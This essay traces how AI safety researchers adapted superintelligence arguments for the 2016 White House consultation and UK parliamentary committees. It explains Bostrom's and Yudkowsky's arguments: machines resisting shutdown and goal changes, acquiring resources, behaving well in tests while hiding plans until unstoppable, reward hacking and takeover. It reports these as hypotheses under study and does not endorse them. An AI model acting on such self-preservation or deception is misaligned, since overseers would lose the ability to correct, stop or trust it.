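# How AI safety researchers adapted superintelligence arguments for official audiences before 2023

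## What was the superintelligence argument, and how did researchers reach officials?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Between about 2014 and 2022, a small community of philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers argued in books and papers that building one might end humanity. During those years, some of them also gave evidence to parliaments, answered government consultations and spoke at international bodies, where most of the audience had no background in the subject.

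AI safety researchers often wrote differently for officials than for each other. Some submissions opened with unreliable software, accidents or autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack), while others named superintelligence explicitly. Adapting an academic argument for an official audience need not be insincere, and most expert witnesses do it to some extent. But people in and around the field disagree about whether the researchers gained credibility this way or left out the part of the argument that mattered most, and judging that requires knowing the original argument.

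### From Good's paper to Bostrom's book

Accounts of the argument usually start with Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind.

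People remember Good for the line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that those who quote it tend to drop the condition at the end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Six years before writing that line, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back further to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

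Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He acknowledged that his remarks might look fanciful, but wrote that to him they were urgent and deserved emphasis "outside of science fiction". In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's longtime assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by machines.

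Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its modern form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the first two steps, and his 2014 book completed the argument.

The superintelligence argument starts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Bostrom's deliberately silly examples, a machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, calculate the decimals of pi, or make paperclips. Chen (2014) reports in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom devised the paperclip case to expose flaws in how people picture superintelligence, which they tend to imagine as a very clever human. If the thesis is right, nobody can count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is good and then do it.

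Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and leaves aside any richer notion of rationality on which some goals would be irrational in themselves. A critic can accept the thesis for that narrow skill and still doubt that a system able to do everything people do, including reflect on its own aims, would go on counting sand. Bostrom answers that a system could fail every such test of reasonableness and still be very powerful, and that power is what matters for predicting what it would do. He also concedes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not show that dangerous goals are likely. To argue that they are, he relies on a further claim, that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

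The second step is instrumental convergence. People can predict some of a machine's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal, because certain things help with almost any goal. A machine can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own survival. It has similar reasons to stop people from altering its goals and to acquire resources. Caplan (2016) reproduces a summary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in Berkeley who was making the argument before Bostrom's book, in which a paperclip-making machine does not hate people but treats their atoms as raw material, so leaving them alive would mean giving up material it could use.

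Bostrom calls these reasons, not drives. Most people have a reason to file a tax return but no drive to do it. He also lists exceptions. For instance, a machine might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust its promises. The second step matters in practice when people try to shut a machine down. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he says that a superintelligent agent at large would presumably foresee an attempt to switch it off and take precautions. He adds that chimpanzees have not had much success in stopping humans.

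The first two steps are frightening only if the machine becomes powerful, and does so too quickly for people to correct it. The third step therefore concerns speed. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, gave two reasons why control might pass suddenly from people to machines. Cheap computing power might accumulate before anyone found the right software, so that the first capable program could immediately run on an enormous scale. The program might then improve itself, much as Good had described. A system that pulled far enough ahead would have what Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that any attempt to stop it would fail.

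This is probably the most contested link. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book-length dispute about it. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that one system could outrun the rest of the world so quickly. If he is right that ability will grow across many competing systems over years, mistakes will show up early and people can fix them, as they do with aircraft and drugs. The final step of the argument would then be much weaker.

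That final step is the treacherous turn. Suppose a machine has the goal of pleasing its sponsor, and it discovers that the most effective method is to turn him into what Bostrom calls "a grinning idiot". The sponsor would not have wanted this, but his wishes are not part of the machine's goal. The machine acts if it is already strong enough, and otherwise it may hide the plan until nobody can resist. Good behaviour during testing is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous system that understood its position would behave well too. The first serious failure may leave nobody in a position to learn from it. Bostrom's "control problem" is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people does what they intend. Later writers usually call it the alignment problem.

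Regulators mostly learn from incidents and rely on tests. The superintelligence argument was awkward for governments because it gives reasons to distrust both.

Bostrom wrote that existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, was "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2008) was blunter in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. He imagined an AI that had gained molecular nanotechnology and could rearrange matter across the solar system without opposition. It would neither hate nor love you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The outcome would be fatal unless the machine considered the effects on people when choosing its actions. Neither author treated extinction as a remote possibility, though both claims are conditional, Bostrom's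 on an explosion happening and Yudkowsky's on a machine with the wrong goals and overwhelming technology.

The argument's vocabulary was a barrier even for sympathetic academics, and a member of parliament with forty minutes for the session was unlikely to find it easier. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first step too "jargony" to know whether he agreed.

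### The evidence on dates

In this field, a timeline is an estimate of when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the main attempt of the period to survey expert opinion. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied.

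Respondents to the questionnaire gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
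| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Respondents also gave a median 75% chance that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. Their answers for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" add up to a 31% chance of a bad long-run outcome, but this figure depends heavily on who replied. About two thirds of the responses came from the two conference groups, whose members had attended events that the authors organised or hosted and knew who was asking. The most-cited authors thought existential catastrophe was a third as likely as the AGI group did. The groups were much closer on dates, with ten years between the earliest and latest medians. So the technical researchers in the sample mostly accepted that human-level machines might come around mid-century but differed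 on how dangerous they would be.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If many people like him declined, the median dates would be too early. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer but got only three replies, which they admit told them almost nothing. They said they aimed to gauge perception, not to make well-founded predictions, but they also concluded that the results were reason enough to study superintelligence "before it is too late".

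The questionnaire is an early example of adaptation for a sceptical audience, in this case other scientists. The authors wanted to avoid terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which would tie the survey to particular groups or opinions. They also thought "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence".

Later surveys did not settle the matter. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, got a median answer of 2057 to the most similar question. It has repeated the survey since, and in 2023 it invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, according to its *FAQ*. As of 2026, expert medians still fall around the middle of the century.

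### The organisations and the official channels

Five organisations employed or supported most of the people concerned. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. AI became one of its main subjects after 2009, when one chapter of a planned book on existential risk grew into *Superintelligence* (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). The university closed the institute in April 2024. The closely related Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started at Cambridge in 2012, with FHI's administrator as its founding executive director.

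The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Yudkowsky's employer, was formerly the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes its purpose as reducing the risk of "a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave research grants and brought AI researchers and the risk community together at conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Unlike the others, it worked mainly on building AI systems.

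These groups sought some of the attention they received from officials. Sandberg says the Oxford Martin School, which paid for FHI's first years, pushed its researchers to answer the "so what?" question and supported policy outreach abroad. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about his work, Bostrom said he wrote *Superintelligence* partly to get people to take the risk seriously and to give researchers specific projects to pursue. He spoke at the United Nations in October 2015. Sandberg names eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to present over the years.

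Researchers had few formal routes to officials. Written evidence is a document that a person or organisation sends to a parliamentary committee's inquiry, and the committee normally publishes it. Oral evidence, called testimony in the United States, is a witness's recorded answers to the committee's questions. A request for information, or RFI, is a US agency's public call for comments on a subject before it makes policy. Governments and international bodies also appoint expert groups to advise them or draft recommendations. The Future of Humanity Institute had around 24 people, and its *Annual Review 2016* (2016) records the institute's written and oral evidence to a House of Commons committee, evidence to a committee of the European Parliament and a response to a White House RFI.

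### Comparing the two kinds of writing

Five features make it possible to set an official document beside the academic argument.

1. Does it name AI that surpasses people, under whatever label? Bostrom put the word in his title.
2. Does it mention human extinction or existential risk? A text can convey alarm with "unintended consequences" and never reach the claim that Yudkowsky made in 2008.
3. Does it give dates? The academic literature had the survey medians to offer, with wide margins and a poor record going back to Good.
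4. Which present-day examples does it use? Bostrom's 2012 paper gets by on paperclips and sand. An official submission is more likely to contain a near-term hook, a present or imminent problem that introduces a concern about much more capable future systems.
5. What does it ask the government to do? Müller and Bostrom called for more research, which a ministry can fund, but they asked for no law, agency or treaty.

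The comparison is limited because much of the contact between researchers and officials left no text. In 2016 alone, the Future of Humanity Institute hosted guests from the Singapore prime minister's office, the Swedish foreign ministry and the French parliament, along with two delegations from a Japanese ministry. It also took part in consultations with the UK prime minister's office and the US Department of Defense. The public record does not show what the researchers told these people, or whether they were franker or vaguer in private than in print.

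The academic papers are also an imperfect record of what researchers privately believed. Sandberg recalls that in the institute's early, poorly funded years, staff felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, sometimes on subjects they thought less important.

Oral evidence needs particular care because witnesses answer the committee's questions. If members ask about driverless cars and jobs, a witness's failure to mention extinction may reflect the members' interests more than the witness's caution. Written evidence is a better test of caution because authors choose what to include, although the inquiry's terms of reference still limit their choice.

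## How did the case change when it was written for the White House in 2016?

In the summer of 2016 the US government asked the public for views on AI, and several researchers who worried about superintelligence responded. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the government's official journal on 27 June and accepted responses until 22 July. It listed eleven topics, ranging from legal questions and social effects to training data and prize competitions. The third was "the safety and control issues for AI", and the last invited any other information that respondents thought the office should have. Respondents could skip topics, but the office would not consider responses over 2,000 words.

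Control was therefore already on the government's list, so researchers could write openly about machines beyond human control. The office also co-hosted four public workshops that year, including one on safety and control in June, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the responses to its request for information on artificial intelligence on 6 September 2016. Felten and Lyons counted 161 of them in *Public Input and Next Steps* (2016). The collected responses, in the office's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), include submissions from Boeing, the American College of Radiology, a truck driver afraid for his job, and a citizen who asked whether nobody there had seen *Terminator*. The office's own report followed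 on 12 October, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

### MIRI's submission

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed the institute's main response, which MIRI put on its website. He began by presenting what might have been the most controversial claim as common ground. AI experts "largely agree", he wrote, that research will eventually produce systems that surpass people in general reasoning and decision-making, which is the goal of the field. But experts disagreed widely about how long it would take and what the systems would look like. They might be autonomous agents, decision-support systems spread over many machines, or teams of people and AIs. He cited Müller and Bostrom's survey for the agreement but did not give its median date of 2040, or any other date.

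Soares then said it was prudent to start technical work because nobody knew when breakthroughs would come and researchers could already do something useful. An official can accept this argument without having an opinion on whether the breakthroughs will come by 2040.

He described the danger in the words of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading undergraduate textbook on AI. Russell was concerned about machines that make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions whose expected results score well on a utility function, a formula that presumably comes from a human designer. Russell saw two problems. The formula may not match human values, which are at best very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it with its task.

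Russell put the first problem in mathematical terms. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, a factory controller might set both the speed of the machines and the amount of waste going into a river, with an objective that counts only output. If a little more waste allows a little more output, the controller will dump as much as it can, because its objective doesn't include the river. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

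Soares then contrasted researchers' worries with Hollywood's usual story, in which a machine becomes conscious, throws off its programming and rebels. Researchers feared almost the opposite, he wrote, that a machine would pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were wrong. This is a fair account of the academic argument, which had never depended on consciousness. But Soares also wrote that researchers' worries "bear little relation to the doomsday scenarios" in films, which a hurried reader could easily take as a denial of doomsday. He was rejecting only the films' explanation of how things go wrong, and did not discuss how severe the harm might be.

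Soares next drew a comparison with what economists call the principal-agent problem, which officials know well. It arises when one party has to get another to act on its behalf and can only do so through incentives. Governments write tax codes, and taxpayers find the loopholes. Regulators try to make companies bear the costs they impose on others, with mixed results. Soares wrote that these problems are hard even though designers can count on some goodwill and common sense from the people involved. An AI optimising a badly chosen objective would have neither, he wrote, and would act on "digital timescales".

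It is probably the best passage in the submission for a policy audience, though the analogy makes mistakes seem easier to correct than MIRI's literature did. A legislature that finds a loophole can close it the following year, but with a superintelligence there might be no second attempt.

About half of the text lists research topics, which Soares sorted under three headings. *Value specification* means designing objectives that capture what the operators intend. His example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model in which an AI works out the goals of the people it serves. *High reliability* means building systems that dependably pursue whatever objective they have. His example was a framework that gives statistical guarantees for some classification problems, which he liked partly because its inventors developed it long before advanced AI existed. *Error tolerance*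 means making systems safe even when the designers have made mistakes, for instance by finding an objective that lets people shut a machine down and gives it no incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown.

Soares named more specific projects under each heading, such as designing machines that explore without high-risk experiments and machines that avoid having large effects on their surroundings. He also recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new agenda led by researchers at Google Brain.

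He turned to policy only at the end. He expected the long-term risks to grow if the designers of "transformative" AI worked under too much time pressure, since people who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety. He therefore said governments should use incentives to encourage cooperation, perhaps through projects that span countries and companies. But he recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", a position MIRI no longer held in its filings of 2024 and 2025. His reasons were that experts were highly uncertain and that AI could save lives in the near future. The same uncertainty that justified starting research early thus also counted against making rules early. That position is defensible, because premature research wastes some money while premature rules can do harm. It is harder to reconcile with his statement that policy should "first and foremost" ensure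 that transformative systems are deployed with care, and he didn't explain how incentives alone would do that.

### What MIRI kept and what it left out

The 2016 version kept the instrumental convergence argument in full. Russell mentions both self-preservation and acquiring resources, and the research on shutdown makes sense only if one takes them seriously. The orthogonality thesis appears only in a milder form, as Russell's point that a utility function "may not be perfectly aligned" with human values.

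The submission leaves out almost all of the argument about speed. MIRI's stated purpose was to make a catastrophic intelligence explosion less likely, but the submission doesn't mention one. Self-modification, which was supposed to drive the explosion, appears only once, in a list of situations that a better decision theory ought to handle. An official who didn't already know the argument would not have seen why it was there. The submission also omits the treacherous turn, which was the main reason to distrust a machine that behaves well in tests.

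Soares didn't mention extinction either, although Yudkowsky had published his sentence about atoms eight years earlier. The worst outcomes in the submission are "unintended negative consequences" and, from Russell, a solution that "may be highly undesirable". The word limit is a poor explanation for the omission, given how much room Soares found for topics like type theory.

The word "superintelligence" is also missing, but Soares may not have dropped it specifically for the White House. He cited an agenda that he had written with Benja Fallenstein as "Agent foundations for aligning machine intelligence with human interests". Two other respondents cited a 2014 agenda by the same pair as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". These appear to be two titles for one paper. If so, MIRI had dropped the word for its academic readers too. The three research headings also came from that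 agenda, which Soares said discusses them in depth. He changed the research programme much less than the reasons he gave for it.

The submission was weakest at conveying how unprepared MIRI's researchers thought the field was. Soares called principal-agent problems difficult, but he was upbeat about the research. He saw "numerous promising avenues" that might yield very strong guarantees about advanced systems, stronger than many people thought possible. His MIRI colleague Andrew Critch, a research fellow, was less upbeat in a separate response to the White House. Critch thought existing work amounted to "early steps" and that researchers probably had many more "fundamental confusions" about future AI systems to uncover.

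Critch was blunter in other ways, writing freely of "super-intelligent" machines and artificial general intelligence, and giving dates. He said expert surveys had medians between 2040 and 2050 for "fully automated super-human intelligence", although he called such timelines highly uncertain. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, dates in that range were for human-level machines, and superintelligence came later. So Critch seems to have made the forecasts sound more dramatic than they were.

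He mentioned present-day problems, such as self-driving car accidents and malfunctioning household robots, only to say that getting machines to share human values matters much more in the long run. A very capable system with the wrong objective, he wrote, could have "drastic and permanent effects on the whole of society". He didn't name extinction, but permanence is a large part of how existential risk is defined. He also warned that some of the problems of controlling superintelligent AI would not show up in near-term technology, so anyone who studied only today's systems might be unprepared. He wanted a theory that could predict a superintelligent machine's behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for testing.

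Critch gave the clearest reason for restraint. He wrote that some people would want to speed up progress on safety by alarming the public, and that this would backfire because experts who face sudden public criticism become defensive and commit to snap judgements, such as that the problem is unimportant or too far away to think about. He thought public concern was not yet warranted, and he wanted scientists to work on the problem first, with support for conferences led by people like Russell, so that they would have good answers when it was.

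This is one person's theory, and he offered no evidence for it. But it shows that at least one MIRI researcher had a considered reason for restraint and was willing to tell the government what it was. When the responses came out, MIRI published a selection that included Critch's franker response.

### The other safety researchers

Nick Bostrom signed the response on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and a new AI research centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. He wrote that AI matching human-level general intelligence, "or even surpassing it", might be possible within decades. He added that without research on safety and control, it "may eventually become difficult" to ensure that such systems behave as their designers intended, and that for sufficiently advanced systems the resulting accidents could pose "serious risks to human society". Two years earlier, he had called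 existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. In the response, the word "superintelligence" appears only in the titles of works he cited.

Bostrom was less careful about dates. He wrote that most respondents to a recent survey thought AI would be able to do most human professions by 2050. He had run the survey with Müller, and its median date for a 90% chance of this was 2075. He left out the probabilities, which made the forecast sound firmer than it was.

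Bostrom's present-day examples were benefits, namely safer roads and better medical diagnosis. To show that the long-term worry was respectable he listed people who shared it, including Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates and then, from within AI, Russell and two of the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He asked the government to fund technical research and to keep in touch with groups like his. He offered four "shovel ready" topics:

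- *Scalable oversight* asks how a system can go on behaving as intended when human feedback becomes rare.
- *Interruptibility* is about removing a machine's incentive to resist when people interfere with it.
- *Reward hacking* covers shortcuts that satisfy the letter of an objective, such as causing problems in order to get the reward for solving them.
- *Value learning* means inferring what people want from their behaviour, even when they are not perfectly rational.

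Bostrom used stronger language than MIRI, calling regulation based on these concerns "extremely premature and undesirable" because current systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society and might not be for decades.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded twice. Richard Mallah wrote that AI systems would quickly become too complex for people to understand, but that pressure for efficiency would lead people to hand over control to them anyway. He cited Bostrom on "perverse instantiation", another name for the Midas problem. He listed Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in his references but did not repeat its discussion of extinction. He gave no date for advanced AI and wrote much of his response about nearer-term issues, including job losses and autonomous weapons, on which he wanted international agreements. He also made the group's only numerical request, that at least 5% of AI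 funding go to safety and related work.

Mallah's warning about races is almost the same as MIRI's, including the mention of cut corners and the phrase "multinational and multicorporate collaborations". One of them must have borrowed from the other, or they shared a draft. Officials who treated the two warnings as independent opinions would have counted at least part of the same opinion twice. In FLI's other response, which MIRI excerpts, Anthony Aguirre made a similar case about values and control, and asked for public money for research that companies and universities were neglecting. He endorsed MIRI's research agenda by name.

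Ian Goodfellow answered the White House for OpenAI, with colleagues and a Bloomberg reporter, Jack Clark. In one short paragraph on alignment, he wrote that "over the very long term" AI systems would need to understand and share their users' values, and that public funding could help researchers start early. Most of his safety section was about weaknesses in existing systems. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a stop sign so subtly that no person would notice, and a machine would read it as a yield sign. He urged the government to check whether military self-driving vehicles were vulnerable to such tricks.

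Goodfellow was more extreme about jobs, though, than anyone at MIRI had been about safety. He wrote that AI would leave most people "permanently unemployable" and that the government should plan for this as it plans for natural disasters. He seems to have been confident that machines would match people at most work, but he treated this as an economic problem. He also wanted easier immigration for researchers, partly because other countries that overtook the United States in AI would be able to "out-smart us". MIRI and FLI had used part of their 2,000 words to ask the government not to think of AI as a competition between countries.

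DeepMind's response, from Sean Legassick, comes directly after Bostrom's in the file. Bostrom had named Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, among the experts who shared his long-term concerns. Legassick didn't mention those concerns. He described AI as a tool to support human experts and thought machines would take several decades to begin to grasp social and cultural context. He asked for ethics courses for computer scientists, strong encryption and a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. He may have left out the founders' concerns because they were personal, or because a company had less to gain from raising them, but the response doesn't show the reason.

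Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was the researcher who wrote most openly about superintelligence. He used the word as a heading and defined it. He explained Good's idea that AI could help to improve AI, and quoted Turing's expectation that machines would at some stage "take control". He gave only a rough timeline. He reported that most researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive well within the century, so it might come in the lifetimes of "our children and grandchildren".

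Even Price did not go as far as warning of extinction. He repeated Good's playful estimate that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, and the warning that the effect might be a loss, but he left out Good's line about human survival. He did argue that it would be a mistake to put the subject off because it seemed too much like science fiction or because other issues looked more pressing. He asked for a standing government body with an explicit focus on the long term, so that short-term concerns would not always push it aside. He seems to have adapted the text from evidence to a British parliamentary committee, since he headed it "Written evidence" and referred to what "the Committee" wanted.

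| Response | AI beyond human ability | Extinction | Dates | Present-day examples | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Soares) | Yes, but not the word "superintelligence" | No | None; experts disagree | Tax codes, company regulation | Technical research, cooperation, no broad regulation |
| Critch | Yes, "super-intelligent" | No, but "permanent effects" | 2040–2050 | Car accidents and household robots, as lesser problems | Support for researchers, no race |
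| FHI (Bostrom) | Yes, in passing | No, but "serious risks to human society" | By 2050 | Road safety and diagnosis, as benefits | Research funding, contact with research groups, no regulation yet |
| FLI (Mallah) | Indirectly | No | None | Job losses, autonomous weapons | 5% of AI funding for safety, weapons agreements |
| OpenAI (Goodfellow) | Only through job losses | No | "Very long term" | Altered road signs, truck drivers | Research funding, security checks, easier immigration |
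| DeepMind (Legassick) | No | No | Decades until AI grasps social context | Health care, biased algorithms | Weapons treaty, ethics training, encryption |
| Price | Yes, "superintelligence" defined | No, but machines may "take control" | Within the century | AI's commercial value | Standing body for long-term issues |

Five of the seven researchers in the table wrote in some form about machines more capable than people, but none mentioned human extinction, the worst effect such machines could have.

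### The company they were in

The rest of the file helps explain why they were careful. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American scientific society, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom's book presented it. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, which was the misreading Soares had tried to prevent. MIRI reprinted all three responses. Christopher Brouns, the citizen who asked about *Terminator*, thought that once robots became self-aware it would be "over for us". If a researcher had written plainly about the end of humanity,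 officials might have grouped his letter with Brouns's.

Still, some people with no connection to the safety groups were less restrained. Manuel Beltran, responding for Boeing, wrote that artificial general intelligence had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Kentaro Toyama, of the University of Michigan, compared future AI to atomic bombs and today's digital technology to toy guns. He wanted licences and government oversight for the riskier systems, with stiff penalties for unauthorised use. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed laws requiring transparency about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. To enforce these laws, he suggested research on how to detect hidden systems by their use of energy and computer chips.

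Even Smith, the sceptic, asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep control. This was closer to regulation than anything Soares or Bostrom had requested.

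## What did British parliamentary committees hear in 2016 and 2017?

Witnesses before a British parliamentary committee have less control over the subject than the people who wrote to the White House had. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence in 2017, explains in an account for the university's Department of Computer Science that a select committee uses the written evidence it receives to plan several months of sessions with witnesses.

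Researchers who worried about superintelligence gave evidence to two inquiries. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held one on robotics and AI in 2016, and the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, held the other in 2017.

### The joint submission to the Commons

Four groups sent the Commons committee a joint document: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a small policy research group in Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, gave both written and oral evidence. According to FHI, he focused on two points, that governments should take a broadly global view of AI and that they should not act on an unstated assumption that its future abilities have a clear upper limit.

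Legislators make that assumption easily. For instance, someone drafting a rule about driverless cars will tend to take for granted that the software only ever drives. The advice includes a central premise of the superintelligence argument, that machines may come to exceed people, but a committee can accept the advice without believing that such machines will arrive or saying when. But the advice also gives no reason for alarm. A member who had never heard of Bostrom's book could reasonably take it to mean that Parliament should leave room for better products.

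Cotton-Barratt also preferred broad principles to narrow recommendations, because people could keep applying them as the technology improved. The Oxford Martin School (2016) adds that FHI proposed regulatory bodies, both in industry and in government, to ensure safe and responsible development. FHI's summary doesn't mention these bodies. If the school is right, the proposal seems at odds with Bostrom's letter to the White House that summer, in which he called regulation based on long-term concerns extremely premature. The two positions are compatible if FHI wanted the bodies mainly to monitor and advise. Still, officials in London and Washington could have formed different ideas of what FHI wanted.

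At least one present-day example seems to have come from the joint submission. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report cites evidence from the Global Priorities Project, apparently the same document, about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In one game, AlphaGo made a move so strange that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned, and the program could not explain the move. This was a good near-term example to open with because it was only weeks old and showed a machine beating people in a way they could not follow, in a game where nothing was at stake.

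The committee also received a blunter text from the same circle, the one that Huw Price of CSER reused for the White House. Price says in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that he coordinated the text with a submission by his colleague Simon Beard on the uncertainty of long-term risks.

### The MPs and the Terminator

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records the full exchanges from the committee's first session, on 24 May 2016. Nicola Blackwood, the chair, introduced AI as one of the government's "eight great technologies", quoted Elon Musk's remark that developing it was like "summoning the demon", and asked what was realistic. Nick Jennings, appearing for the Royal Society, replied that general AI of the kind in the movies was an extremely long way off.

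Jennings shared the first panel with Stephen Muggleton, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, Philip Nelson, who chaired the UK's research councils, and Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. They mostly wanted to talk about investment, skills and productivity. Graham Stringer, one of the MPs, apologised for asking what he called the "Terminator" question. In the film, the weapons system Skynet becomes self-aware and decides that it no longer wants human beings to look after it. Stringer asked whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control like that, and if not, why not.

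Buckingham answered that if the committee went too far down the "sci-fi route", it would miss what mattered, the effect on jobs and growth. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by such a thing in their lifetime. Stringer pressed them on the more distant future. Nelson said the future was notoriously difficult to predict, and added that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

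Apart from the reference to self-awareness, Stringer's question was more or less the one in Bostrom's book, and he kept pressing it when the panel tried to move on. Nelson's answer depends on regulators seeing the trouble coming while they can still act. The treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until nobody can stop it, is an argument against relying on that, but nobody on the panel raised it.

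Members kept bringing up films. Jim Dowd had found the same premise in *Star Trek*'s "The Wrath of Khan", and asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people. Blackwood ended the first panel by drawing everyone back "from the apocalyptic abyss". In the second, Chris Green mentioned *Demolition Man*, and Blackwood mentioned *Captain America: Civil War* to show that she was up to date. Five of the eight members present referred to science fiction, counting Matt Warman, who asked to set "the Skynet problem" aside.

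Cotton-Barratt didn't mention any films, but politicians continued to do so. When the committee reported in October, its interim chair, Tania Mathias, told the press that AI had some way to go before it matched the robots in *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

### Cotton-Barratt on dates

Cotton-Barratt attended the first panel and then appeared in the second with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group concerned with weapons. Because of this, a good part of the session was about autonomous weapons. Blackwood asked both men how close we were to general-purpose intelligent machines and what they would mean for society.

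He began by saying that it was extremely hard to be confident. Across several surveys of people who work on AI, he said, the average expert expected the chance of human-level machines to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work in a field may be optimistic about it, but they also know the technology better than outsiders do.

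Cotton-Barratt described the evidence to the committee more carefully than Bostrom or Andrew Critch would to the White House in July. He gave the probabilities along with the dates, applied the dates to human-level AI, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and explained why the experts might be wrong.

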